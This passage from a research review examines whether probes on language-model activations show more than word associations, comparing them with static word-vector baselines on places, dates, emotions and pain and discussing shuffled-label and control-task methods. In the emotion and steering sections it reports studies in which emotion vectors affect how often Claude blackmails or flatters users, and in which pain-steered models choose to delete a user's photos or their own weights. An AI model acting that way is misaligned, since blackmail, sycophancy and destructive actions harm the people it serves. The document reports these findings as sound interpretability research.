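A high R² therefore shows mainly that a probe can sort items into the right group. To measure accuracy within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlated what was left, which gives the within-country r in the table. For Llama-2 it is 0.36 for latitude, so the probe explains about 13% of the variation in latitude within countries. The entity vectors explain about 6%, and averaged GloVe vectors less than 1%. None of the representations ordered people well within centuries. The highest correlation was 0.14, for the entity vectors.

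Some of Llama-2's lead over word vectors appears within continents, where its latitude predictions correlate with the true latitudes at 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GloVe. But the country oracle reaches 0.92, so knowing each place's country would also be enough to match Llama-2's correlation.

Barenholtz then replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all variation within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging by century in the same way raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. The probe's detail within groups was mostly noise, and its largest errors came from putting items in the wrong group.

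The oracle is a limited benchmark because it is given the true country, while Llama-2 must infer it from the name alone. A model with an excellent but slightly imprecise map could also score below 0.96. The comparison shows that a score of 0.9 doesn't require a map, but it doesn't rule out that Llama-2 has one.

### Removing what static vectors predict

Two representations can get similar scores for different reasons. To check whether Llama-2's probe relies on the same information as the static vectors, Barenholtz split the activations into two parts. A linear map B, fitted on the training items, predicts the activations from the static vectors, so that

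A = SB + (A − SB).

SB is the part of the activations that static vectors can predict linearly. A new probe on the remainder, A − SB, shows how well places and dates can be predicted without it. SB accounts for at most a third of the variance in the activations, but removing it cut Llama-2's R² for place coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors used. For year of death, R² fell from 0.78 to about 0.3.

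Removing that much variance might damage a probe regardless of which directions are removed, so Barenholtz ran two nulls. One removed random directions that held the same share of the variance. The other repeated the procedure with the static vectors assigned to the wrong items, to check whether the regression itself did the damage. Both left the scores almost unchanged, so the effect of the original removal depends on the match between each name and its own word associations.

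The overlap could still consist of nothing more than country and century, which both representations contain. Barenholtz therefore removed group membership first, by subtracting everything in the activations that a label for the item's country or century can predict. Next, he removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond that. For Llama-2-7B, the results were as follows, again with latitude before longitude:

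| Removed from the activations | Places: R² | Within-country r | Figures: R² | Within-century r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Group | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Group and static vectors | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Group and random directions | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Without group membership, the probe's R² falls to almost zero, so nearly all of it came from sorting items into countries and centuries. But the within-country correlation rises to about 0.55, so Llama-2's activations contain more information about where places are within a country than the standard probe recovers. The original probe presumably used its weights mainly to separate countries, because almost all of the variance is between them.

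Most of that finer knowledge also remains after the static vectors are removed. The correlation falls to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude, a modest drop but reliably larger than the drop from removing random directions. This is the best evidence in the study that Llama-2 has spatial information beyond the baseline, though it applies only to averaged word vectors and linear prediction. For historical figures, the static vectors account for most of the weak ordering within centuries.

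Llama-2's activations contain more information about places and dates than the static vectors do. Adding the static vectors to the activations raised R² by no more than 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly everything the probe could get from the vectors.

### Holding out countries, continents and periods

In an ordinary random split, the probe trains on other places from every country in the test set. Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that such a probe could simply learn each country's position, so they trained new probes, each with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. This error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for a random one. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from training. Predictions for the missing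 country tended to lie in the right direction relative to other countries but at the wrong absolute position. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference.

They called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry itself, and noted that a hierarchy of group features could produce the same result. A probe trained without Norwegian places can still put Norway's towns near Sweden and Denmark because of associations the three countries share, and static word vectors capture such associations too.

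Barenholtz also removed nearby places from the training data by holding out whole continents. Every representation then did worse than guessing the mean. For Llama-2, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas held out, Llama-2's median longitude error was 153 degrees, enough to place American locations in the Old World.

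This is a very hard test, and failing it is weak evidence that a model lacks a map. A probe trained only on the other continents gets hardly any examples with far-western longitudes. If coordinates are spread over several waves, as the theory of co-occurrence predicts, weights that fit one part of the range may not work on another. The result does undercut the idea that success on held-out items shows a general coordinate system, since that success depends on training the probe on other examples from the same region.

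The language models did better than the static vectors when a whole period was held out. Barenholtz divided the figures into five blocks by year of death and held out each in turn. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe, word2vec and the entity vectors all scored below zero. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years and GloVe's was 183. These predictions are poor, but they show a difference between the two kinds of representation that R² on a random split doesn't.

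Researchers can also hold regions out of a language model's own training. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London. They found that the way they encoded coordinates affected recall of known locations differently from performance in withheld districts.

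### How fair the baseline is

The entity vectors have some large advantages. They start with the place or person already identified, while a language model has to infer this from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Because the tool can use links between articles, the vectors can reflect connections that editors made deliberately, such as a link from a town to its province, as well as which words appear together. Barenholtz therefore describes them as an existence proof, not an evenly matched competitor. They show that fixed associations can support most of the probe's score once the entity a name refers to has been identified.

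The entity vectors cover only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and those items are easier for every representation. Llama-2's R² for latitude is 0.89 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on places without one. GloVe's drops from 0.48 to 0.34. Since the drops are similar, the comparison between the representations is probably sound, but the absolute scores are higher than they would be on the full set.

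In other ways the baseline is too weak, since averaged vectors give only a lower bound on what word associations can support.

The most serious limitation is that the largest language model in the comparison is Llama-2-7B, from 2023. Godey and colleagues ran Gurnee and Tegmark's places through many families of models and found that R² rises consistently with size. Repeating the activations to make them longer didn't raise R², so larger models don't score higher merely because their probes have more weights. But R² has little room left to rise. Llama-2-70B already scores 0.91 and the country oracle 0.96, so a better map in a larger model would mainly change the error in kilometres and the correlation within countries.

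Studies of newer models give mixed evidence on whether they locate places more precisely than by country, and none of the studies includes static vectors. *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) tested only French towns, so knowing the country was no help. When asked for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous municipalities, the best model, with 24 billion parameters, was off by 87 km on average, which is much finer than sorting places by country. Linear probes also became more accurate as models grew to 32 billion parameters. However, *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle coordinates, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 matched coordinates to the right country 81.1% of the time and to the right city 12.9% of the time. Some gap is inevitable because cities are smaller targets, and a model can fail to use information that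 a probe could recover.

### The same kind of evidence read as grounding

In September 2026, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, came to a more ambitious conclusion from similar evidence. They studied text embeddings, single vectors that commercial models produce for a whole piece of text. Instead of fitting a probe, they chose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, such as far north and far south, and added up the differences between their vectors to get an axis:

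d = Σ (p₁ − p₂).

A text's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and d. With two pairs and a Google embedding model, the scores for names of well-known places correlated with latitude at 0.80 and longitude at 0.94. Feuerstein and colleagues take results like these as further evidence that embeddings "encode grounded information about the real world".

The method has an advantage over ridge regression because it has no fitted weights, so it cannot learn the position of every country from thousands of labelled examples. This answers the worry that the probe supplies the map, but the map could still come from word associations, since the paper has no static-vector baseline. In a separate test on news articles, its control was an axis built from randomly chosen examples. Like shuffled labels, this control rules out noise, but averaged word vectors would probably pass it too.

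Several of the paper's own observations are consistent with word associations. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, and Feuerstein and colleagues suggest as one possible reason that the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty" pulled it away. In a test of longitude on cities, the input included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the text already gave the coarse location. Their time axis for news articles could order dates between its seed examples but couldn't extend reliably to earlier or later ones. They attribute this to changing topics rather than an abstract sense of time. They also list topical drift and jargon as possible sources of the signal, and report only preliminary tests that mask names and dates.

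The two papers agree on most of the facts. They disagree partly about whether a statistical origin counts against a representation at all, which no probe score can settle. A simpler question is how much of the 0.94 comes from word associations. The same two seed pairs would define an axis in GloVe or Wikipedia2Vec, and the correlation along that axis would be the baseline to exceed.

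## The same baseline applied to emotion and pain

Earlier claims about what language models represent concerned places and dates, and two papers from 2026 extend them to emotions and pain. Averaged static word vectors reproduce much of the papers' evidence that a simple model can detect these states in text, even when the text never names them. But word vectors do worse than language models on several tests of pain, and they produce no behaviour to compare with the models'.

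### Difference-of-means directions

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 205,200 short stories, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, and told it never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over the other emotions' stories. According to Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the resulting vectors group related emotions together, and their strongest components track valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is). Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as encoding broad emotion concepts, and report that the vectors influence how often Claude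 blackmails or is sycophantic. They use the term "functional emotions", which doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a single pain direction in each of 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 200 first-person sentences, each followed by "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, such as a knife slicing into a finger. The other half are controls, which describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The direction is

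v = (average activation over pain sentences) − (average activation over controls).

If activations had two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for pain and (1, 2) for the controls, v would be (2, −1). A new sentence with activation (2, 1) would score 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, and one with activation (1, 3) would score −1. A higher score means the sentence is more like the pain sentences. Both research groups also "denoise" their directions by removing the main components of variation among neutral or control texts, taking enough components to explain half of the variance.

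AUC measures how well the scores separate two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Suppose three pain sentences score 5, 3 and 2, and three controls score 4, 1 and 0. The pain sentence scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Across the 25 models, AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences not used to construct the direction, and from 0.85 to 0.94 on a second set written to a rigid template.

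### Averaged word vectors on pain and emotion

Barenholtz repeated the pain analysis, replacing each sentence's activation with the average of its static word vectors. The held-out AUC was 0.85 to 0.88 on the main set and 0.77 to 0.80 on the templated one. In an earlier independent review of the pain paper, classifiers based on surface features of the wording had reached at most 0.73 and 0.67 on the same two sets, and the reviewers concluded that the separation was not lexical. However, training a keyword classifier on "slices" does not help it classify "stabs", whereas static vectors place related words near each other. Using static vectors closes about half of the gap between the keyword classifiers and the language models.

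Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used a replication corpus. Its creator had given the same prompt to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, for 12 emotions and 100 topics. The corpus contained 709 stories after texts that broke the rules, almost always by naming an emotion, were discarded. The test set was 188 stories on topics absent from training. Barenholtz built one set of directions from the training stories and another from only the static vectors of the 12 emotion names.

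| Static vectors | Directions from stories: AUC | Directions from stories: accuracy | Directions from names: AUC | Directions from names: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41% | 0.75 | 28% |
| word2vec | 0.87 | 48% | 0.78 | 33% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51% | 0.80 | 31% |

Accuracy is the share of stories whose best match among the twelve emotions is the correct one. Uniform guessing would give 8.3%, and always choosing the most common emotion would give 11.2%. Even the directions from names, which were computed without any stories, do about three times as well as that.

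This tests the method, not Claude's representations. The stories have a different author, and there are far fewer of them. The rerun also includes no language-model score on the same 188 stories, so it doesn't show how much Claude's activations would add.

Hollowell made a closer comparison using a different model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories to the original design and extracted emotion vectors from Gemma. He then built a second set of vectors by averaging Gemma's input embeddings over the same stories, without running any of the model's layers. The similarities among the 171 emotions in the embeddings were already close to those two-thirds of the way through the network, with a score of 0.88 where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest component correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.48 in the embeddings and 0.72 in the network. The second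 component correlated with arousal at 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 in the network.

Hollowell's results support the claim that arousal becomes one of the most prominent components only in the later layers, which is narrower than his conclusion that the network has to build arousal for itself. As he notes, earlier research had recovered human ratings of emotional words from static vectors, although arousal wasn't among their leading components. Its prominence in Gemma also depends on the analysis, since the median correlation fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171. Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated.

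### Why banning the emotion word is not enough

The ban on naming the emotion was meant to ensure that the vectors reflected concepts rather than words, but a story about an emotion still uses the vocabulary of the situations that cause it. In Sofroniew and colleagues' example for "desperate", a man faces arrest, he has lost his job and his wife has left him. The story never uses the word "desperate", but many of its words often occur near "desperate" in other texts, and static vectors record those co-occurrences.

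Barenholtz checked this on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. He used a list of 244 words to remove every comment containing an emotion's name, a synonym or a related form, which eliminated about a quarter of the comments. The average AUC of the static vectors fell only from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81, so most of the signal came from other words.

The same problem affects more careful stimuli. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 vignettes without emotion words, including one about a table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. Probes on six language models distinguished the vignettes from neutral texts with an AUC of 1.00. Keeman concludes that this falsifies the "keyword-spotting hypothesis", and it does count against a model that only detects words like "devastated". But Keeman checked for remaining verbal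 cues with keyword lists of 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions. "Urn" would pass that check, and its static vector presumably lies close to those of words about death and mourning. Without a static-vector baseline, we can't tell from the perfect score whether the probes detect an understanding of the situation or word associations.

*AIPsy-Affect* (2026), which describes a set of emotional texts without emotion keywords, acknowledges that the remaining words can still be associated with emotions. Calling a child a "scheduling problem" may be associated with disgust in training data even though neither word expresses it. VADER, a sentiment scorer that uses a fixed word list, also rated the emotional texts differently from their neutral counterparts because of the words describing the situations. Matching each emotional text with a neutral one on the same topic reduces the problem, but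 some difference in vocabulary remains.

### How the choice of baseline makes pain look distinct from fear

Part of the case for a pain direction, rather than a general distress direction, was its low cosine similarity with the fear direction, but that similarity depends heavily on what researchers subtract.

Suppose the first entry of an activation measures general distress and the second measures something specific to pain. Neutral sentences average (0, 0), fear sentences (2, 0) and pain sentences (2, 1). If we subtract the neutral average from both, the pain direction is (2, 1), the fear direction is (2, 0), and their cosine similarity is 0.89. Now suppose that three of the five control categories are as distressing as fear and the other two are neutral, so the controls average (1.2, 0). Subtracting that from the pain average gives a pain direction of (0.8, 1), and its similarity with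 the fear direction drops to 0.62. Denoising against the controls then removes the distress entry, because the controls differ only in that entry. This reduces the similarity to zero, although the activations haven't changed.

Tagliabue and colleagues recognised this in a revision and published the similarities under two further baselines. Barenholtz computed the same quantities for static vectors:

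| Pain compared with | Average subtracted | Language models (mean) | Static vectors (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Controls for pain, neutral for fear (original) | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Fear | Neutral for both | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Fear | Controls for both | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Negative emotion | Controls for pain, neutral for negative emotion (original) | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Negative emotion | Neutral for both | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
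| Negative emotion | Controls for both | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Both baselines are valid. Subtracting neutral text shows that pain has a lot in common with other kinds of distress, and subtracting the controls isolates what remains. But averaged word vectors give nearly the same results, so the low similarity with fear is not evidence of anything beyond word associations. Sadness is an exception. Under the original construction, its similarity with pain is 0.38 in the language models and only 0.10 to 0.19 in the word vectors.

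### Tests of pain that word averages fail

The static pain direction separates pain from intense positive experiences poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71 on the main sentences and at most 0.60 on the templated ones. The directions in all 25 language models do separate the two. Static vectors may reflect intensity as much as pain.

In a version of their paper dated 31 October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues replied with their own word-vector test, which they say Barenholtz inspired. They found almost the same AUC, 0.84 to 0.88, but argued that separating two sets of sentences only requires telling their meanings apart, and that a real equivalent of the pain axis should share its other properties. For example, the main and templated sentences produce similar directions in language models (cosine similarity 0.61) but not in static vectors (0.14 to 0.30).

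Their most important example concerns whether the model or the user is being harmed. They scored 420 conversations in which the user attacks or pressures the model, describes their own suffering, or discusses something neutral. In the language models, harm to the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than user suffering. In four sets of static vectors, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. However, the conversations also differ in content, since the attacks are mostly hostility and the accounts of suffering include grief and broken bones.

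A better-controlled test changed the target and kept the rest of the wording, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". This lowered the pain score by 0.39 to 0.51, about half of its rise above neutral conversations. Averaged word vectors would barely change, so that half must depend on context. Wording could still explain the other half, which remained when the model was no longer the target.

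Sensitivity to context doesn't mean the model represents harm to itself. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant made the attacks and the user was about to reply, the gap was still 0.98. The direction may track harm to whoever speaks next, which would help a model predict a hurt reply from any character. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) found in three models that first-person pain moved the score about twice as far as the same pain in the third person, relative to matching controls. But when identical insults targeted the assistant, a coworker or the user, those aimed at the assistant scored clearly highest in only 3 of 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 15 of 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B. In most later layers, harm to other people scored higher.

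Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Averaged vectors aren't a useful baseline here. Changing one number in a 50-word text moves the average by only a fiftieth of the difference between the two numbers' vectors, and in the same direction whether the number is a dose of poison or a sum of savings. A model whose fear score rises with the dose and falls with the savings must be combining the number with its context.

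### What steering adds

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Tagliabue and colleagues steered a version of Qwen2.5-32B that they had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings, and asked it to press one of two buttons. The table shows how often it chose the first option:

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
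| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Ferrara repeated the choice between the photos and the lamp. Without the fine-tuning, the model deleted the photos in 80% of trials under pain steering and 29% under sadness steering. The pain direction has a strong and fairly specific effect, which comparing AUC scores could not reveal.

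It is less clear that the effect resembles pain. The steered model pressed a free pain-relief button less often than the unsteered one. On about half of the prompts, it named the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse. The added vector was about 60% as long as the activation, and a vector half as long left most choices nearly unchanged. Insults raise the unsteered model's pain score, but it then chose the harmful button in 0 of 560 trials. Removing the direction made no visible difference in 24 of the 25 models, though they showed little distress to begin with.

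Steering effects can also work through word associations. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that steering along valence and arousal changes how often models refuse requests or flatter users. Their proposed explanation, "lexical mediation", is that words typical of refusal and of compliance differ in valence and arousal, so steering directly raises the probability of one group or the other. If so, steering along an emotion direction can change behaviour even if nothing in the model works like an emotion.

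Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion directions instead of adding them, to test whether models normally rely on them. They derived eight directions from GoEmotions and removed them from two small Qwen models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they removed random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses of 0.66 and 0.57 points were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models seem to make some use of these directions, but Khan and colleagues note that the effect may come from general sentiment information rather than specific emotions.

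## Shuffled labels and random networks as baselines for probes

Besides static word vectors, researchers use shuffled labels and random networks as baselines for probes. Shuffled labels show how well a probe can score by luck, and random networks show how well it can score on an untrained network. Neither baseline tests the co-occurrence explanation, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to word associations along with everything else, and an untrained network hasn't learned any word associations.

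### The permutation test

In a permutation test, the researcher reassigns the labels to the items at random, fits a new probe and records its score. After B such runs, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 shuffled runs match or beat the real probe, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099. With only 20 runs, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

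The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. If the labels had nothing to do with the activations, the real score would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all B + 1 scores. With 100 shuffled runs, it would rank first with probability 1/101, or about 0.0099. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the test therefore controls false positives for any B, and that more runs only allow smaller p-values. A p-value of 0.0099 from 100 runs shows that the real probe scored higher than every shuffled one, but it doesn't show by how much. To measure the margin, researchers often report a z-score, which is the real score minus the average null score, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores.

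Each shuffled run has to repeat every choice the researcher made, including the choice of layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect correctness in medical question answering. With shuffled labels, their average AUC over all layers was 0.488, slightly below chance, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case because the best of many random scores tends to be high. The real probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, above both figures, but a weaker result might have beaten only the average.

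*Excess Separability* includes this choice in its test. For every shuffle, it computes the probe's accuracy at each layer, subtracts the accuracy of a baseline made from nuisance features, and keeps the largest difference across layers. This takes little computing for a linear regression probe, because its held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. The researcher computes the matrix once per layer and multiplies it by each shuffled list, so 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

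The same rule applies to directions that researchers build from labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) reports a direction that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale, in five levels of 15. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the researchers shuffled the levels but kept the direction fixed, and weaker when they rebuilt the direction after each shuffle. The first test favors the ordering because the fixed direction was built from the real labels.

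### Why word associations pass a plain shuffle

Shuffling the coordinates of places might give Oslo the latitude of Nairobi. Places whose names are associated with "fjord" would no longer tend to lie in the north, and probes on static word vectors and on Llama-2 would fail equally badly. With the real coordinates, both probes would easily beat their shuffled versions. In the geography study by Liétard and colleagues, the error of a linear probe on word2vec was half as large with the real coordinates as its average over ten shuffled versions.

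Researchers sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from a shuffle than it supports. The medical study concluded that its probe detected correctness, "not spurious structure in the hidden states". But if correct answers in the data tended to use different words from incorrect ones, a probe that detected only those words would also fall to chance when the labels were shuffled. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), on models of brain-wave recordings, interprets its shuffles more carefully. Some of its probes beat all their shuffled versions, with p = 0.0099. The paper concludes that the scores depend on the labels, but not that they are free of confounding.

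### Shuffling only within countries

A researcher can make the test harder by shuffling coordinates only among places in the same country. Each place then still has coordinates in the correct country, but its position within that country is random.

Suppose we have three Norwegian towns, Bergen, Oslo and Tromsø (latitudes 60, 60 and 70), and three Kenyan ones, Kisumu, Nairobi and Mombasa (0, −1 and −4). A predictor that uses only the country guesses 63 for every Norwegian town and −2 for every Kenyan one. The six latitudes can be assigned to the six names in 720 ways. The predictor does as well as it does on the real data only when all three Norwegian latitudes go to Norwegian towns, which happens in 3! × 3! = 36 of those assignments. Its p-value is therefore 36/720, or 0.05, and would shrink quickly with more towns. If we shuffle only within countries, the predictor gets the same score in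 all 36 arrangements, so p is 1.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate between groups, proves that shuffling labels only within each set is valid if every assignment of labels within a set is equally likely under the null hypothesis. It also warns that the test statistic must change when the labels move. The gap between the highest and lowest score in a set, for example, stays the same under any reordering, so p would always be 1.

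For a similar reason, R² is a poor statistic for the within-country test. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude among Gurnee and Tegmark's places, so a probe trained on coordinates shuffled within countries would still have a high R². The within-country correlation works better because shuffling brings it to zero on average.

Barenholtz did not run this shuffle, but his results suggest the likely outcome. On 6,690 test places, the within-country correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. If the places were independent, random shuffles would typically give correlations of about ±0.01. Nearby towns are not independent, so the real margin is smaller, but GloVe might well beat the shuffles too, because words can distinguish regions within a country, as "fjord" does for western Norway. Shuffling within countries rules out the explanation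 that a probe recovers only the country. To test whether Llama-2 encodes more than word associations, we still have to compare its 0.35 with GloVe's 0.06, or with the 0.25 that static entity vectors reach on the places they cover.

Researchers already use restricted shuffles for other properties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUC was higher than that of their shuffled versions by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, so position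 alone can't explain their scores.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An ordinary shuffle also shows little about how much computation the probe does itself. A powerful probe can memorise thousands of shuffled labels and still score at chance on new items, because random labels follow no rule that generalises. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe with an attention mechanism predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, against 32% for a linear probe. A version trained on random labels reached 28%, about chance. The paper concludes that its probes read out information rather than "performing separate extra computation". But a probe trained on random labels would fail to predict the real answers however much computation it could do.

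Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed random labels that a powerful probe can learn. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it kept in all sentences. "Ran" might always count as an adverb, for example. Most words in the test set also appear in the training set, so a probe can score well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help. They defined

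selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The neural networks gained only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 20 on the random one, so their high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, helped little. On a harder task, finding each word's grammatical parent, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

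Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to decode from it.

High selectivity mainly counts against memorisation by the probe. Nouns appear in similar contexts to other nouns, so a representation of only word associations could also make the real tags easier to learn than random ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong if the rival explanation is co-occurrence.

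Selectivity can also conflict with other measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its new type of probe reached 74.5% accuracy on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite.

### The information-theoretic objection

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has merely learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy. They proposed that a probe should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

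I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A more accurate probe gives a better estimate of H(T | R), so researchers should use the most accurate one they can train.

Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, so a network's activations contain no more of this information than the sentence does. They contain just as much if every word in every sentence gets a distinct activation, since one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. A network with random weights would usually meet that condition too. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

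They also criticised control tasks directly. A lookup table of the training words solves such a task almost perfectly, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memory. Control tasks also remove ambiguity. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single tag in the control.

Their alternative keeps the real labels and degrades the representation. They replaced each multilingual BERT activation with the word's fastText vector and measured how much more uncertainty about the label remained. English part-of-speech tags have 3.61 bits of uncertainty. FastText left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and the largest was 8.8%. The negative gains are impossible in theory and come from training probes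 on limited data. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT gained in all eleven languages, by up to 12.2%.

This is the static-vector baseline from the earlier sections, applied to grammar. Barenholtz applied it to places and pain six years later. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what context contributes, because most words keep the same tag in nearly every context.

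Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction. They showed that

probe loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + (mismatch between the probe and the true probabilities).

A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that randomising the labels and degrading the representation have nearly the same error if the randomisation is perfect. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in each of three languages, the rankings by the two criteria had correlations of 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other loss, were correlated just as weakly.

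Most later work gave up on total information and measured how easily a probe can extract it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is useful without the key. They therefore count only the information that a chosen type of probe can use, and measure what a layer adds to a baseline B:

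score of a probe on B and the activation together − score of a probe on B alone.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the activation's score can understate what a layer adds if the layer has lost information that the baseline still has. ELMo's first and second layers added 0.20 and 0.16 bits about part of speech to the word embeddings when measured by subtraction, but 0.22 and 0.20 bits when measured by conditional probing. About half of the second layer's apparent deficit compared with the first was therefore information already in the embeddings. The two methods should nearly agree for places, because Barenholtz found that adding static vectors to Llama-2's activations raised R² by at most 0.01.

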